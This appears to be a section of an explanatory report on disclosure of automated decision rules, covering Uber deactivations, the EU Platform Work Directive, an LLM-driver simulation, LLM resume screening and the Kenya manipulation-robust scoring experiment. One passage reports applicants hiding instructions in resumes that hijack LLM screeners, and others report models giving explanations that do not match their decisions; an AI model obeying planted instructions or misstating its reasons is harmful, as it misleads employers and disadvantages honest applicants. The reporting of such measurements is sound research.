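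Regulators have since imposed much larger penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts over ratings, with no human involved. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

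The fraud-prevention argument applies to only one of these two triggers. A driver who invents trips could use a list of fraud indicators to avoid detection, but one who knows the minimum rating can raise his own mainly by pleasing passengers, which is what Uber wants. Uber could therefore have warned drivers about their ratings without helping anyone cheat.

Warnings about fraud would also do little to help people whom the software wrongly accuses. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Like Els with her low water use, the workers who were cleared needed someone to hear their side before the decision.

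### Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive

Article 9 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a platform to tell workers the main parameters of its automated decisions, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's behaviour affects the decisions. The platform must explain this in plain language by the first working day, and again before it makes changes that affect working conditions. These duties also protect genuinely self-employed people.

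The laws that applied to Carla and Greta gave them reasons only after the decision. The main improvement here is that workers should get the information earlier. Hanna, a hypothetical driver in Tallinn, should receive hers before her first passenger gets in. Suppose she wants to know when low ratings will make her lose her account.

| What Hanna wants to know | What Article 9 gives her |
|---|---|
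| Whether software is involved | Yes, and in which kinds of decisions |
| The factors | The main ones |
| Their direction | Yes, since the platform must explain how her behaviour counts |
| Their weight | Their relative importance, but not necessarily numbers |
| The threshold | The grounds for suspension, but perhaps not the exact figure |
| How long the rule will last | No promise, but notice before important changes |

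The missing numbers could matter a great deal. Suppose the app flags drivers whose last 100 ratings average less than 4.60, and Hanna's average is 4.62. If a one-star rating replaces an old five-star one, she falls to 4.58. A notice that passenger ratings are the most important factor in suspensions would be true, but she couldn't learn from it that a single one-star rating could get her flagged. If she knew, she could sign up with a second app while she still had an income from the first.

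In a legal comparison, Rosin and Parviainen conclude that the directive widens earlier European transparency rights but requires disclosure of parameters and logic, not formulas (cited in Wang and Fielbaum, 2026, *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*). Courts have had little chance to decide how detailed the disclosure of "relative importance" must be.

The directive also requires that a human make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. This helps Hanna if the reviewer sees that the passenger who gave her one star was drunk and abusive. But it also makes the outcome harder to predict, because the reviewer may consider things that no notice mentions. Most drivers would probably accept less predictability in exchange for human review.

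Some rules would do harm even if everyone knew them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. A sick courier who understood this rule could have protected her shifts only by working. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing such systems, so the representatives can object to a rule before it applies.

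Most workers in the EU do not yet have these rights. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for implementing the directive, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Key provisions of a Czech draft law should take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Germany had published no draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026).

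Until national law puts a directive into effect, it generally binds states but not private companies. A driver in Berlin therefore can't demand Hanna's notice from the same app, and has to rely on the GDPR rights that the London drivers had to go to court to enforce.

### A simulation of drivers who know the rule

Article 9 is so new that there is little experience of how drivers behave once they know a platform's rules. In October 2026, Wang and Fielbaum simulated their behaviour for one kind of decision, repositioning, with language models acting for the drivers. Trips often end away from where the next passengers are waiting, so a platform may offer an idle driver money to move to another zone, which the driver can refuse.

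The simulated platform used a measure of shortage to set its prices:

$$g=\frac{\max(0,\ q-s-a)}{q},\qquad \text{fare}=p\,(1+g)\,\ell$$

Here *q* is the number of recent requests in a zone, *s* the number of idle drivers there, *a* the number of drivers about to arrive, *p* the base rate and *ℓ* the length of the trip. With 20 requests, 12 idle drivers and 3 about to arrive, the shortage is 5/20, and fares for trips from that zone rise by 25%. Payments for moving into a zone also rise with its shortage.

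Wang and Fielbaum compared two ways of deciding which drivers to move. A reactive policy counts the passengers each zone has just lost because no car was available, and sends drivers to cover those losses with as little travel as possible. An anticipatory policy forecasts demand and pays for a move only if the driver is expected to bring in more commission than the move costs.

The main experiment simulated 500 drivers working in Manhattan for one day, with 52,461 ride requests drawn from real taxi records from March 2016. A language model called Jev made every driver's decisions, with instructions to maximise that driver's net income. In one condition, Jev was given information about the market but not the rules. In the other, it was also given six plain paragraphs explaining the rules at the level of detail Article 9 requires, with no formulas or numbers. Jev answered all 17 test questions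 about the rules correctly.

| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repositioning offers refused, rules hidden | 78% | 81% |
| Repositioning offers refused, rules disclosed | 25% | 27% |
| Effect of disclosure on the platform's daily commission | −$1,990 | +$950 |
| Effect on its daily payments for repositioning | +$3,430 | +$620 |
| Effect on its daily profit | −$5,420 (−3.7%) | +$330 (+0.2%) |
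| Effect on each driver's daily income | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

Disclosure changed the drivers' behaviour in almost the same way under both policies, but the platform lost money only under the reactive one. While that policy's rules were hidden, drivers refused most of its offers and then often drove to the same places unpaid. Once they knew the rules, they took the offers, and the platform had to pay for moves it had been getting free. Many of these payments were also wasted because, late in the evening, the policy kept sending drivers to zones that had lost passengers earlier, where they found few new passengers. The loss came from a badly designed rule, whose cost had stayed hidden because drivers refused most of the offers.

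The drivers did not gain under the reactive policy either. Fares fell by about $6,600 a day across the fleet. Drivers receive 70% of fares, so they lost about $4,600, more than the extra $3,430 they received for moving. In another run, only 100 drivers had an AI agent, and the other 400 did whatever the platform asked. Disclosure lowered the income of those 100 by nearly $14 a day under the reactive policy. They could have kept refusing offers as before, so they seem to have used the information badly, even though they had passed a test on the rule.

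Wang and Fielbaum also describe a "win-win-win", in which driver income, platform profit and the share of passengers served each rose by 10–12% under the anticipatory policy. The comparison is between self-interested drivers and drivers who obey every instruction, and the gains appeared whether or not the drivers knew the rules. Telling drivers the rules changed each driver's income by less than 1% under either policy.

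The simulation is only weak evidence against the worry that drivers will game disclosed rules. In a smaller version with ten drivers, the disclosed rules explained that turning down a passenger could raise the next fare in the zone, and the simulated drivers almost never turned one down. But a driver who refuses a passenger loses a whole fare, while the other drivers share the benefit. In real ride-hailing markets, researchers have studied a better-known tactic, where drivers log off together until surge pricing starts. The simulated drivers could hardly have learned this, because they could not log off and remembered only the recent history in each prompt. Measuring how much real people game a disclosed rule would take a field experiment.

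It is also uncertain whether human drivers would accept so many more offers. The agents that weren't given the rules still saw fares, idle drivers and recent requests for every zone, which is far more information than the coloured surge map that frustrated the interviewees in New Jersey. Some of the change may also have occurred because reading six paragraphs about how the platform works can make its offers look more attractive to a language model. The experiment compared those paragraphs with a blank section, not with a text of the same length that revealed nothing.

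The simulated drivers had no ratings and could not lose their accounts, so the simulation left out the decision that drivers fear most. It also left out fraud detection, where Uber and Ola had argued that they needed secrecy.

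## AI screening of job applicants

Hanna's platform has to tell her the main parameters of its automated decisions. An employer that screens applications with a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would find it hard to do the same, because there may be no such parameters to list.

Ines, a hypothetical programmer, applies for a job that requires experience with web interfaces, databases and automated testing. The employer's software extracts the text of her resume and combines it with the job requirements in a prompt that instructs a language model to rate her suitability from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees only applicants who score at least 70, and Ines scores 68.

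The employer wrote the prompt and chose the threshold, but nobody wrote a rule that turns her resume into a 68. Greta's platform had at least trained its classifier on examples of threats, whereas an employer can use a general-purpose model that nobody has adapted to hiring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many smaller companies and government agencies do this, though business secrecy makes them hard to count.

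### The same applicant with different results

How a model rates an applicant can depend on whether the employer asks for a score or a shortlisting decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs. One model gave a programmer's resume an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. But when they asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, the model's answer was yes every time, with or without those qualifications.

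The same score can also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers and found cutoffs from 53 to 73. Ines's score of 68 would be well above the cutoff for one model and below it for another.

If the employer asks a model to compare resumes, their order can affect its choice. All four models picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found the opposite, an advantage for items early in the prompt. Ines can't control where her resume appears, and with findings that conflict, she wouldn't know which position to choose.

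When software puts many items into one prompt to save money, the result for each can depend on the others. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured this with social media comments and students' short answers, not resumes. Shuffling the items into new batches of 25 changed 11–22% of decisions with small models and 6–15% with larger ones. One correct answer got full marks on its own but only partial credit in two of three batches.

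Applicants control their wording, but its effects are hard to foresee. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the resumes of 102 invented candidates without changing their qualifications. They padded the text, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the style, or scrambled the layout as a bad file conversion would. Depending on the model, this changed the results of between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because the models were small, about a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified people, and a tie that became a narrow win counted as a change.

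Larger models are more dependable. Castleman and colleagues created pairs of candidates in which one had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other and was otherwise equal. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and the overall results were similar with three different prompts. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 87–93% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 83–90% of the time. In most of the errors, the model chose neither candidate. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better, but many applicants for a competitive job probably differ by only about one qualification.

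Chance seems to play a smaller part. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models score every application four times. The scores for the same application had an average standard deviation of half a point or less on a ten-point scale. This variation matters mainly to applicants near the threshold.

Updates can be more disruptive. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of resumes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three models and their immediate successors rate research proposals. Replacing a model with its successor changed 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and one of the new versions gave 93% of the proposals the same score. All five updates in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) changed how strictly the models graded essays. For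 peer review, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed and rechecking any threshold whenever the version changes, and employers would be wise to do the same.

Even if the employer published its prompt, model version and threshold, Ines would not have a rule she could read. But if the model was publicly available, she could run it on her own resume and see her score.

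### What applicants can exploit

Language models tend to favour text written by language models, and often their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models produce new versions of 2,245 resumes that people had written before AI writing tools were common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own resumes. The models favoured their own text over another model's much less consistently than over human writing.

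The advantage is smaller when everybody uses AI. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 stronger candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters. The letters that did best stayed close to the wording of the job advertisement and were easy to read. Small free models that run on a laptop did worst, so Pagan and colleagues worry about applicants who can't pay for better ones. But many commercial chatbots have free versions, so the gap between rich and poor applicants may be narrower than this suggests.

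An applicant can't rely on these preferences. Letters written by GPT-4o-mini were among the most favoured when the screening models were given only the letter, but fell slightly below average when the models were also given the resume. Employers can also reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues cut the preference for a model's own text over human writing by 17–63%, either by instructing the model to ignore where a resume came from or by combining its votes with those of smaller models.

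Some applicants hide instructions to the screening software in their resumes, according to a 2025 New York Times report that Roy and colleagues cite. In the researchers' tests, such instructions worked about 96% of the time without safeguards and less than 6% of the time when the system clearly separated resume text from the employer's instructions.

Hidden instructions are plainly gaming, but Ines has other options that are harder to classify.

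| What Ines could do | What it changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a database course | Her ability | People with the time and money |
| Add database work she forgot to mention | The accuracy of her resume | Anyone who knows that it counts |
| Have a favoured AI model rewrite her resume | The wording | Anyone who can guess the model and has access to it |
| Invent a database job | The accuracy of her resume, for the worse | Anyone willing to lie |

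The course is a genuine improvement. Adding the forgotten work is like Ana's correction of the wrong speeding fine, because it gives the employer better information without changing anything about Ines.

The rewrite fits the definition of gaming, because it raises her score without making her a better programmer. But if the screening model gives lower scores to resumes that people wrote themselves, she may only be removing an unfair penalty. Someone applying in a second language has an even better reason to use AI. The harm comes when everyone does it, because employers can then learn little about applicants from good writing. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on Freelancer.com, where widespread AI use made written applications so uninformative that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often.

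### The Eightfold lawsuit

On January 20, 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which sells candidate-ranking software to employers such as Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Both had applied for jobs through web addresses containing "Eightfold.AI" and never got an interview. They allege that the company collected social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and used them to give applicants "Match Scores" from zero to five. According to National Law Review's summary of the complaint, the software filtered out lower-scoring applicants before any human read their applications, and nobody told them that a report on them existed.

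The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers credit files. If they are right, applicants would be owed notice, access and a way to dispute errors. Unlike refused borrowers, they would also be warned before an employer rejected them because of a report. The employer must send the warning with a copy of the report, then wait a reasonable time before sending the final notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. An applicant could therefore correct a mistake while the job was still open.

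Kistler told The New York Times, "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue" (quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes*, 2026). A copy of the report could show her a false job title, but not necessarily how the software turned correct facts into a low score or what would raise it.

Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or customers provide, according to Particle.news' *Job Applicants Sue Eightfold AI Over Secret Hiring Scores, Citing Credit-Reporting Laws*. In April 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The denial matters to this argument because a company that gathers outside information about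 people and sells the resulting reports looks more like a credit bureau than a supplier of software that employers use.

The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). It was still undecided on October 1, when Mills surveyed such lawsuits in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026). TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question instead of judges stretching a decades-old law. The better-known suit against Workday, another maker of hiring software, is about discrimination, so a win for the plaintiffs could end the use of an unlawful criterion without revealing the other criteria to applicants.

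### Notice before use

Since July 2023, New York City law has required employers to tell candidates at least ten business days before using an automated tool in hiring. That doesn't give Ines enough time to learn databases, but she could rewrite her resume. Enforcement was weak for years. Mills reports that state auditors called it "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city issued its first real fines in 2026.

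Under California's new privacy regulations, employers that already use automated decision-making technology have until January 1, 2027 to issue compliant notices. According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, a notice must include the technology's purpose, how it makes decisions, how people can see the data about them, and how they can opt out or, where an exception applies, appeal to a human.

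The regulations let a business leave trade secrets out of its explanation, along with information that would weaken its security or fraud defences. An employer could reasonably keep secret how it detects hidden instructions. But if it also treated the list of qualifications it scores as a trade secret, Ines would learn little from the notice.

A second limit, which may matter more, is that the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Ogletree, an employer falls outside them if trained reviewers actively consider the output along with other relevant information. The rules would therefore cover a firm that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 70, but not one whose recruiters see the score and properly review each case. The score can still influence those recruiters. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in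 which a language model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

The employer could give complete and truthful notice that a language model compares each resume with the advertised requirements and that applicants need 70 points. Ines would then know the threshold and roughly what counts, but not that her resume would get a 68.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets job applicants ask an employer, after a decision, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision was based on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most recruitment software, and significantly affected the applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

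The right in Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so applicants probably can't use it before then. In the meantime, if software effectively made the decision, they can still rely on the GDPR, the law used in the SCHUFA lawsuit.

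An employer can easily produce such an explanation by asking the language model why it gave Ines a 68 and forwarding the answer, but the explanation is hard to trust. Roy and colleagues found that the reasons models gave often didn't match their decisions. Castleman and colleagues saw models cite "better formatting" as the reason for choosing one of two equally qualified candidates, even though the resumes had similar formatting. If Ines received that explanation, she might reformat her resume and get the same score.

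### Letting applicants test the system

Employers could let people try the AI screening tool before they apply. An applicant would upload her resume, see her score, add database work she had forgotten to list, and see the new score. She would learn how the system treats her without having to understand the model.

Testing would also expose faults that a written notice would miss. Ines might discover that the software had lost half her resume because of its two-column layout. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an outside audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial tools that predict applicants' personalities. The tools' results changed with irrelevant details such as the file format.

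With enough tests, outsiders could work out roughly what the system rewards. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses artificial freelancer profiles to infer how much weight a model implicitly gives each characteristic. A campaign group could test an employer's screen the same way and publish the results, giving applicants a rough version of Ana's formula.

The obvious abuse is to keep rewording a resume until it passes. Suppose rewording alone, with no change in content, moves Ines's score around its average of 68 with a standard deviation of 3 points. One version then has about a 25% chance of reaching 70. If she tests *n* independent versions and submits the best, her chance of passing is

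$$1-(1-0.25)^n$$

The chance that at least one version of an application passes is about 58% with three tests and over 99% with 20. An applicant who used a program to write and test hundreds of versions would almost always pass, while an equally qualified applicant who submitted one honest version usually wouldn't. People could use the same tests to find false claims or hidden instructions that the software fails to catch.

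The employer could limit each person to a few tests, but people can open several accounts. Making the screen less sensitive to wording would work better. Testing twenty versions helps Ines only because irrelevant changes affect her score, which is also why she couldn't predict it.

It could also return a checklist instead of a score. From "Automated testing: found. Databases: not found", Ines could see what to add to her resume or learn, and she would get less help in polishing her style. But the checklist has to be accurate. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from resumes, detection rates ranged from 26% to 87% across models. A model at the low end would often mark a skill as found when Ines's resume didn't mention it.

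A test result is useful only while the model version, prompt and threshold stay the same, so the employer couldn't change any of them until the application deadline. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers instead of everyone above 70, Ines can't learn from a test whether she will be among them, because some of her competitors haven't applied yet.

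## The Kenya phone experiment: what it cost to reveal a scoring rule

If employers let applicants test their screening software, some applicants would use the tests to game it. Lenders, tax officials and platforms give a similar reason for keeping their rules secret. In a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) found that revealing an ordinary scoring rule made its errors 23% larger. When they revealed a rule trained to account for gaming, its errors were only 9.3% larger than those of the ordinary rule when kept secret.

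### An app modelled on digital credit

In Kenya, "digital credit" apps lend small sums to people based on how they use their phones. According to a 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers try to learn how the lenders make their decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

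Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that paid rewards instead. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Every Wednesday it offered a new challenge worth up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10.

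In some weeks the app paid a fixed amount whatever people did, which showed the researchers their normal habits. In other weeks it paid for a single habit, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers chose the habit and the amount at random, so they could measure how much people would change each habit for money.

In the last weeks of the study, the app offered a reward "if the Sensing app guesses that you are a high-income earner". Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology. The researchers knew the true answers, mostly from a survey at enrolment, so they could compare what the app paid each person with what it should have paid.

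The researchers randomly varied how much participants knew. Some saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and a calculator with sliders. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later received the same challenge with the formula hidden.

The team registered the design with the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' randomised trials, and planned for about 1,200 participants. A larger budget later let them recruit more. They also extended the study after problems with data uploads, and discarded one week because of a server blackout.

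In a departure from the plan, the researchers also looked for targets where the ordinary rule and the gaming-resistant rule differed enough. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. The average loss is therefore probably larger than it would have been for randomly chosen targets.

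### Why a published rule goes wrong

The app's rules were linear, like Ana's formula:

$$\pi(x)=\alpha+\beta' x$$

Here *x* is a list of a person's habits, *β* is what the rule pays for each of them, and *α* is a fixed amount. Changing a habit costs time, money or bother, and the model assumes that this cost grows with the square of the change. A person whose natural habits are *x* therefore chooses new habits *x\** that maximise

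$$\alpha+\beta' x^*-\tfrac{1}{2}(x^*-x)'C(x^*-x)$$

where the matrix *C* records how costly each habit is to change. She keeps going until the next small change would cost as much as it earns, which happens at

$$x^*=x+C^{-1}\beta$$

For a single habit, the change is simply the reward divided by the cost.

Suppose a lender looks at applicants' texts and calls. Every applicant naturally sends either 10 more or 10 fewer texts a week than average and makes 10 more or 10 fewer calls, with all four combinations equally common. In the lender's past records, the right loan was always $100, plus or minus $20 depending on texts and plus or minus $10 depending on calls. An ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit past records, so it gives exactly those weights.

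The lender then publishes the rule. Half of the applicants in each group cannot change their habits. For the other half, counting texts and calls in tens, the cost in *C* is 4 for texts and 50 for calls. They send 20/4 = 5 tens, or 50, more texts, which adds $100 to their loans for $50 worth of effort. They make only 10/50 = 0.2 tens, or two, more calls, which adds $2. Texts were the better guide before publication, but now they mostly show which applicants can send 50 extra messages to get a larger loan.

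Juma texts and calls a lot and can't change his habits. Kioni does little of either but can change hers.

| | Juma's loan | Kioni's loan | Typical error, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right amount | $130 | $70 | |
| Ordinary rule, secret | $130 | $70 | $0 |
| Ordinary rule, published | $130 | $172 | $72 |
| Ordinary rule, published, all loans cut by $51 | $79 | $121 | $51 |
| Robust rule, published | $109 | $91 | $15 |

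The typical error is the root mean square, which counts large mistakes more heavily. Cutting all loans by the average gain from gaming reduces this error a little, but it takes $51 from Juma, who didn't game. If everyone gamed equally, the lender could subtract the same $102 from each loan and every loan would be right again, although the borrowers would have wasted their effort. The errors that remain after the cut come from differences in people's ability to game.

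Björkegren and colleagues call their alternative a strategy-robust rule. It chooses the weights that will work best after people have responded to them:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ E\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta'(x+C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *y* is the right decision, and *E* is an average over people with different habits and costs. Without the term *C⁻¹β*, this is ordinary regression. In the example, the best whole-dollar weights are $7 for ten texts and $9 for ten calls, with the fixed amount lowered to $93. Texts keep a little of their weight because they still carry information. This protection against gaming leaves the lender with a typical error of about $15 even if nobody games.

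Many firms instead keep the rule secret and retrain it when it stops working. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining on the latest data made the rule swing between high and low weights on the easily changed feature, and each new version failed when people responded to it. When the rule was retrained on all the past data, it eventually became stable, with slightly higher error than the robust rule. For someone in Ana's position, every swing would be a new formula. A lender that has allowed for gaming has less reason to keep changing its rule, so applicants can rely on it for longer.

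### What people changed, and how well they guessed

The researchers used the single-habit challenges to estimate *C*. Dividing a 1-cent reward by each cost gives the amount a typical person would change that habit in a week.

| Habit rewarded at 1 cent each | Estimated weekly increase |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 0.2 |
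| Seconds added to the average evening call | Almost none |

Texts are cheap to send, and a friend can easily send some back. Simple counts were generally easier to change than measures of how much a habit varied from day to day. The phone's average battery level was among the best predictors, but people could easily raise it by charging more often.

The individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, people sent 24.5 more texts a week for each US cent offered per text, with a standard error of 16 texts. But taken together, the responses to the rewards were far too large to be due to chance.

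People who rated their technical skills as advanced found habits about 9% easier to change, but this difference did not explain most of the variation between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found habits twice as easy to change as someone at the 10th. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put this ratio at 2.5.

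Participants who knew only the target (what the score was meant to measure) were bad at guessing the rule. Under the income rule, participants earned money for making calls and lost money for sending texts, but on average those who knew only the target made fewer calls and sent more texts. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts, although neither change was statistically significant. Across all the targets, habits moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the estimates when the rule was secret and in 75.4% when people could see it.

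### How much accuracy the rules lost

The main results average the typical error in payments over eight targets. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a common kind of regression that drops weak predictors.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the secret ordinary rule's (standard error 4.2 points), which is the right comparison for a lender that now uses a secret ordinary rule and is considering a published robust one. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by about 11%.

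The figures have changed between drafts, which averaged different sets of targets. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues reported losses of 23% and about 8%, based on three targets and fewer than 500 weekly observations of people who had seen a formula. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) reported 17% and 6% for income and intelligence alone. The latest figures come from about 2,500 weekly observations of people who had seen a formula. The robust rule lost less in every version, which is more reassuring than the return of 23% in the latest figures.

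The loss also varied widely between targets. For income, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error from $3.55 to $3.68, or about 4%, which could easily be chance. Most of the average loss must therefore come from other targets. Four of the eight targets measured phone use itself, such as how many texts somebody had sent in the first week. Anyone can look like a heavy texter by sending texts, so these targets may account for much of the loss.

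One of the researchers' checks makes the size of the loss less certain. They repeated the comparison without people whom the app had previously paid to change the same habits. With the formula disclosed, the robust rule still had a lower error than the ordinary rule ($4.11 against $4.68). But the ordinary rule's error was higher when it was secret ($5.12) than when it was disclosed. The secret figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents, so this doesn't show that disclosure helped. The evidence for the robust rule's advantage is therefore firmer than the evidence for a 23% loss.

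The rules were also not very accurate to begin with. Phone habits explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. In the intelligence challenge, about half of the participants should have received $10 and the rest nothing, so paying everyone $5 would have produced a typical error of about $5. The researchers' final version of the ordinary rule was barely better, with an expected error of $4.97 even if nobody gamed it.

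The percentage loss measured with such weak rules may not apply to a more accurate credit score. If gaming adds errors unrelated to the existing ones, the rise from $3.78 to $4.64 implies roughly $2.70 of new error, because the squares of independent errors add together. That much new error would raise a typical error of $2 to about $3.35, an increase of more than two-thirds.

However, people gamed the ordinary rules much less than the model predicted. Based on responses to single-habit rewards, it forecast an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. Its forecast for the robust rule was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. A lender could therefore estimate how accurate a robust rule would be after disclosure without publishing it first, but a forecast that disclosure would make its current rule far less accurate may be too pessimistic.

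### How real lending differs

The rewards averaged less than $4, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but larger loans give people more reason to game the scoring rule. In the model, if every payment is ten times as large, people change their habits ten times as much and gain a hundred times as much money, or ten times as much relative to the size of the loan. Real habits have limits, since nobody can send texts all day. But a determined fraudster can buy 30 SIM cards and invent 30 customers instead of changing his own habits, and this doesn't get harder with the square of the number of texts, as changing habits does in the model.

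Participants also kept their rewards, whereas borrowers must repay their loans. An honest borrower therefore gains less from an extra dollar of credit than a participant gained from an extra dollar of reward, but someone who plans to default gains all of it. Disclosure could therefore cost lenders more, because the people with the most to gain from gaming would be the worst customers. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that gaming did much more damage when the people a decision-maker wanted to reward were worse at gaming than others. When those people were better at it, gaming made the ordinary rule slightly more accurate because it helped to identify them.

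The rules in the experiment used no more than three habits, so participants could read them on a small screen. Real lenders may combine hundreds of factors in ways that no applicant can follow. Publishing such a model would probably cause less gaming but also tell people less about what to do. A lender that switched to a short linear rule so that people could understand it might lose accuracy even before anyone gamed the rule. The experiment didn't measure that loss because both of its rules were already short and linear. The experiment also paid a little more for each extra call, whereas a lender with a pass mark gives a reason to game mainly to people who could reach that mark.

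The experiment may exaggerate how much ordinary applicants would game a scoring rule. The app openly invited people to earn money by seeming to be a certain type of person, and according to the 2020 draft, staff had also discussed with participants how to change different habits. Many borrowers would never think of sending texts to get a loan, or would consider it dishonest. But the experiment may also understate gaming, because participants had only a week to respond to each challenge. Borrowers would have months to learn, and if a trick worked, somebody would sell it, as American brokers sold places on strangers' credit cards.

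Calling more often doesn't raise anyone's income, so any response to the income formula could only be gaming. A real credit score also rewards genuine improvements, such as paying on time, so a lender may gain from some responses to disclosure. Björkegren and colleagues noted in 2020 that their model leaves out behaviour that improves the outcome itself, though they thought it could be extended. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost Carla's bank to tell her that paying off about $600 would get her the loan.

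A lender that wants a robust rule needs to know how easily people can change each habit. As an alternative to an experiment, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The costs of changing habits implied by their answers correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30, compared with 0.75 in the 2020 draft. Even so, rules based on these guesses did noticeably better in simulations for income, though not for intelligence.

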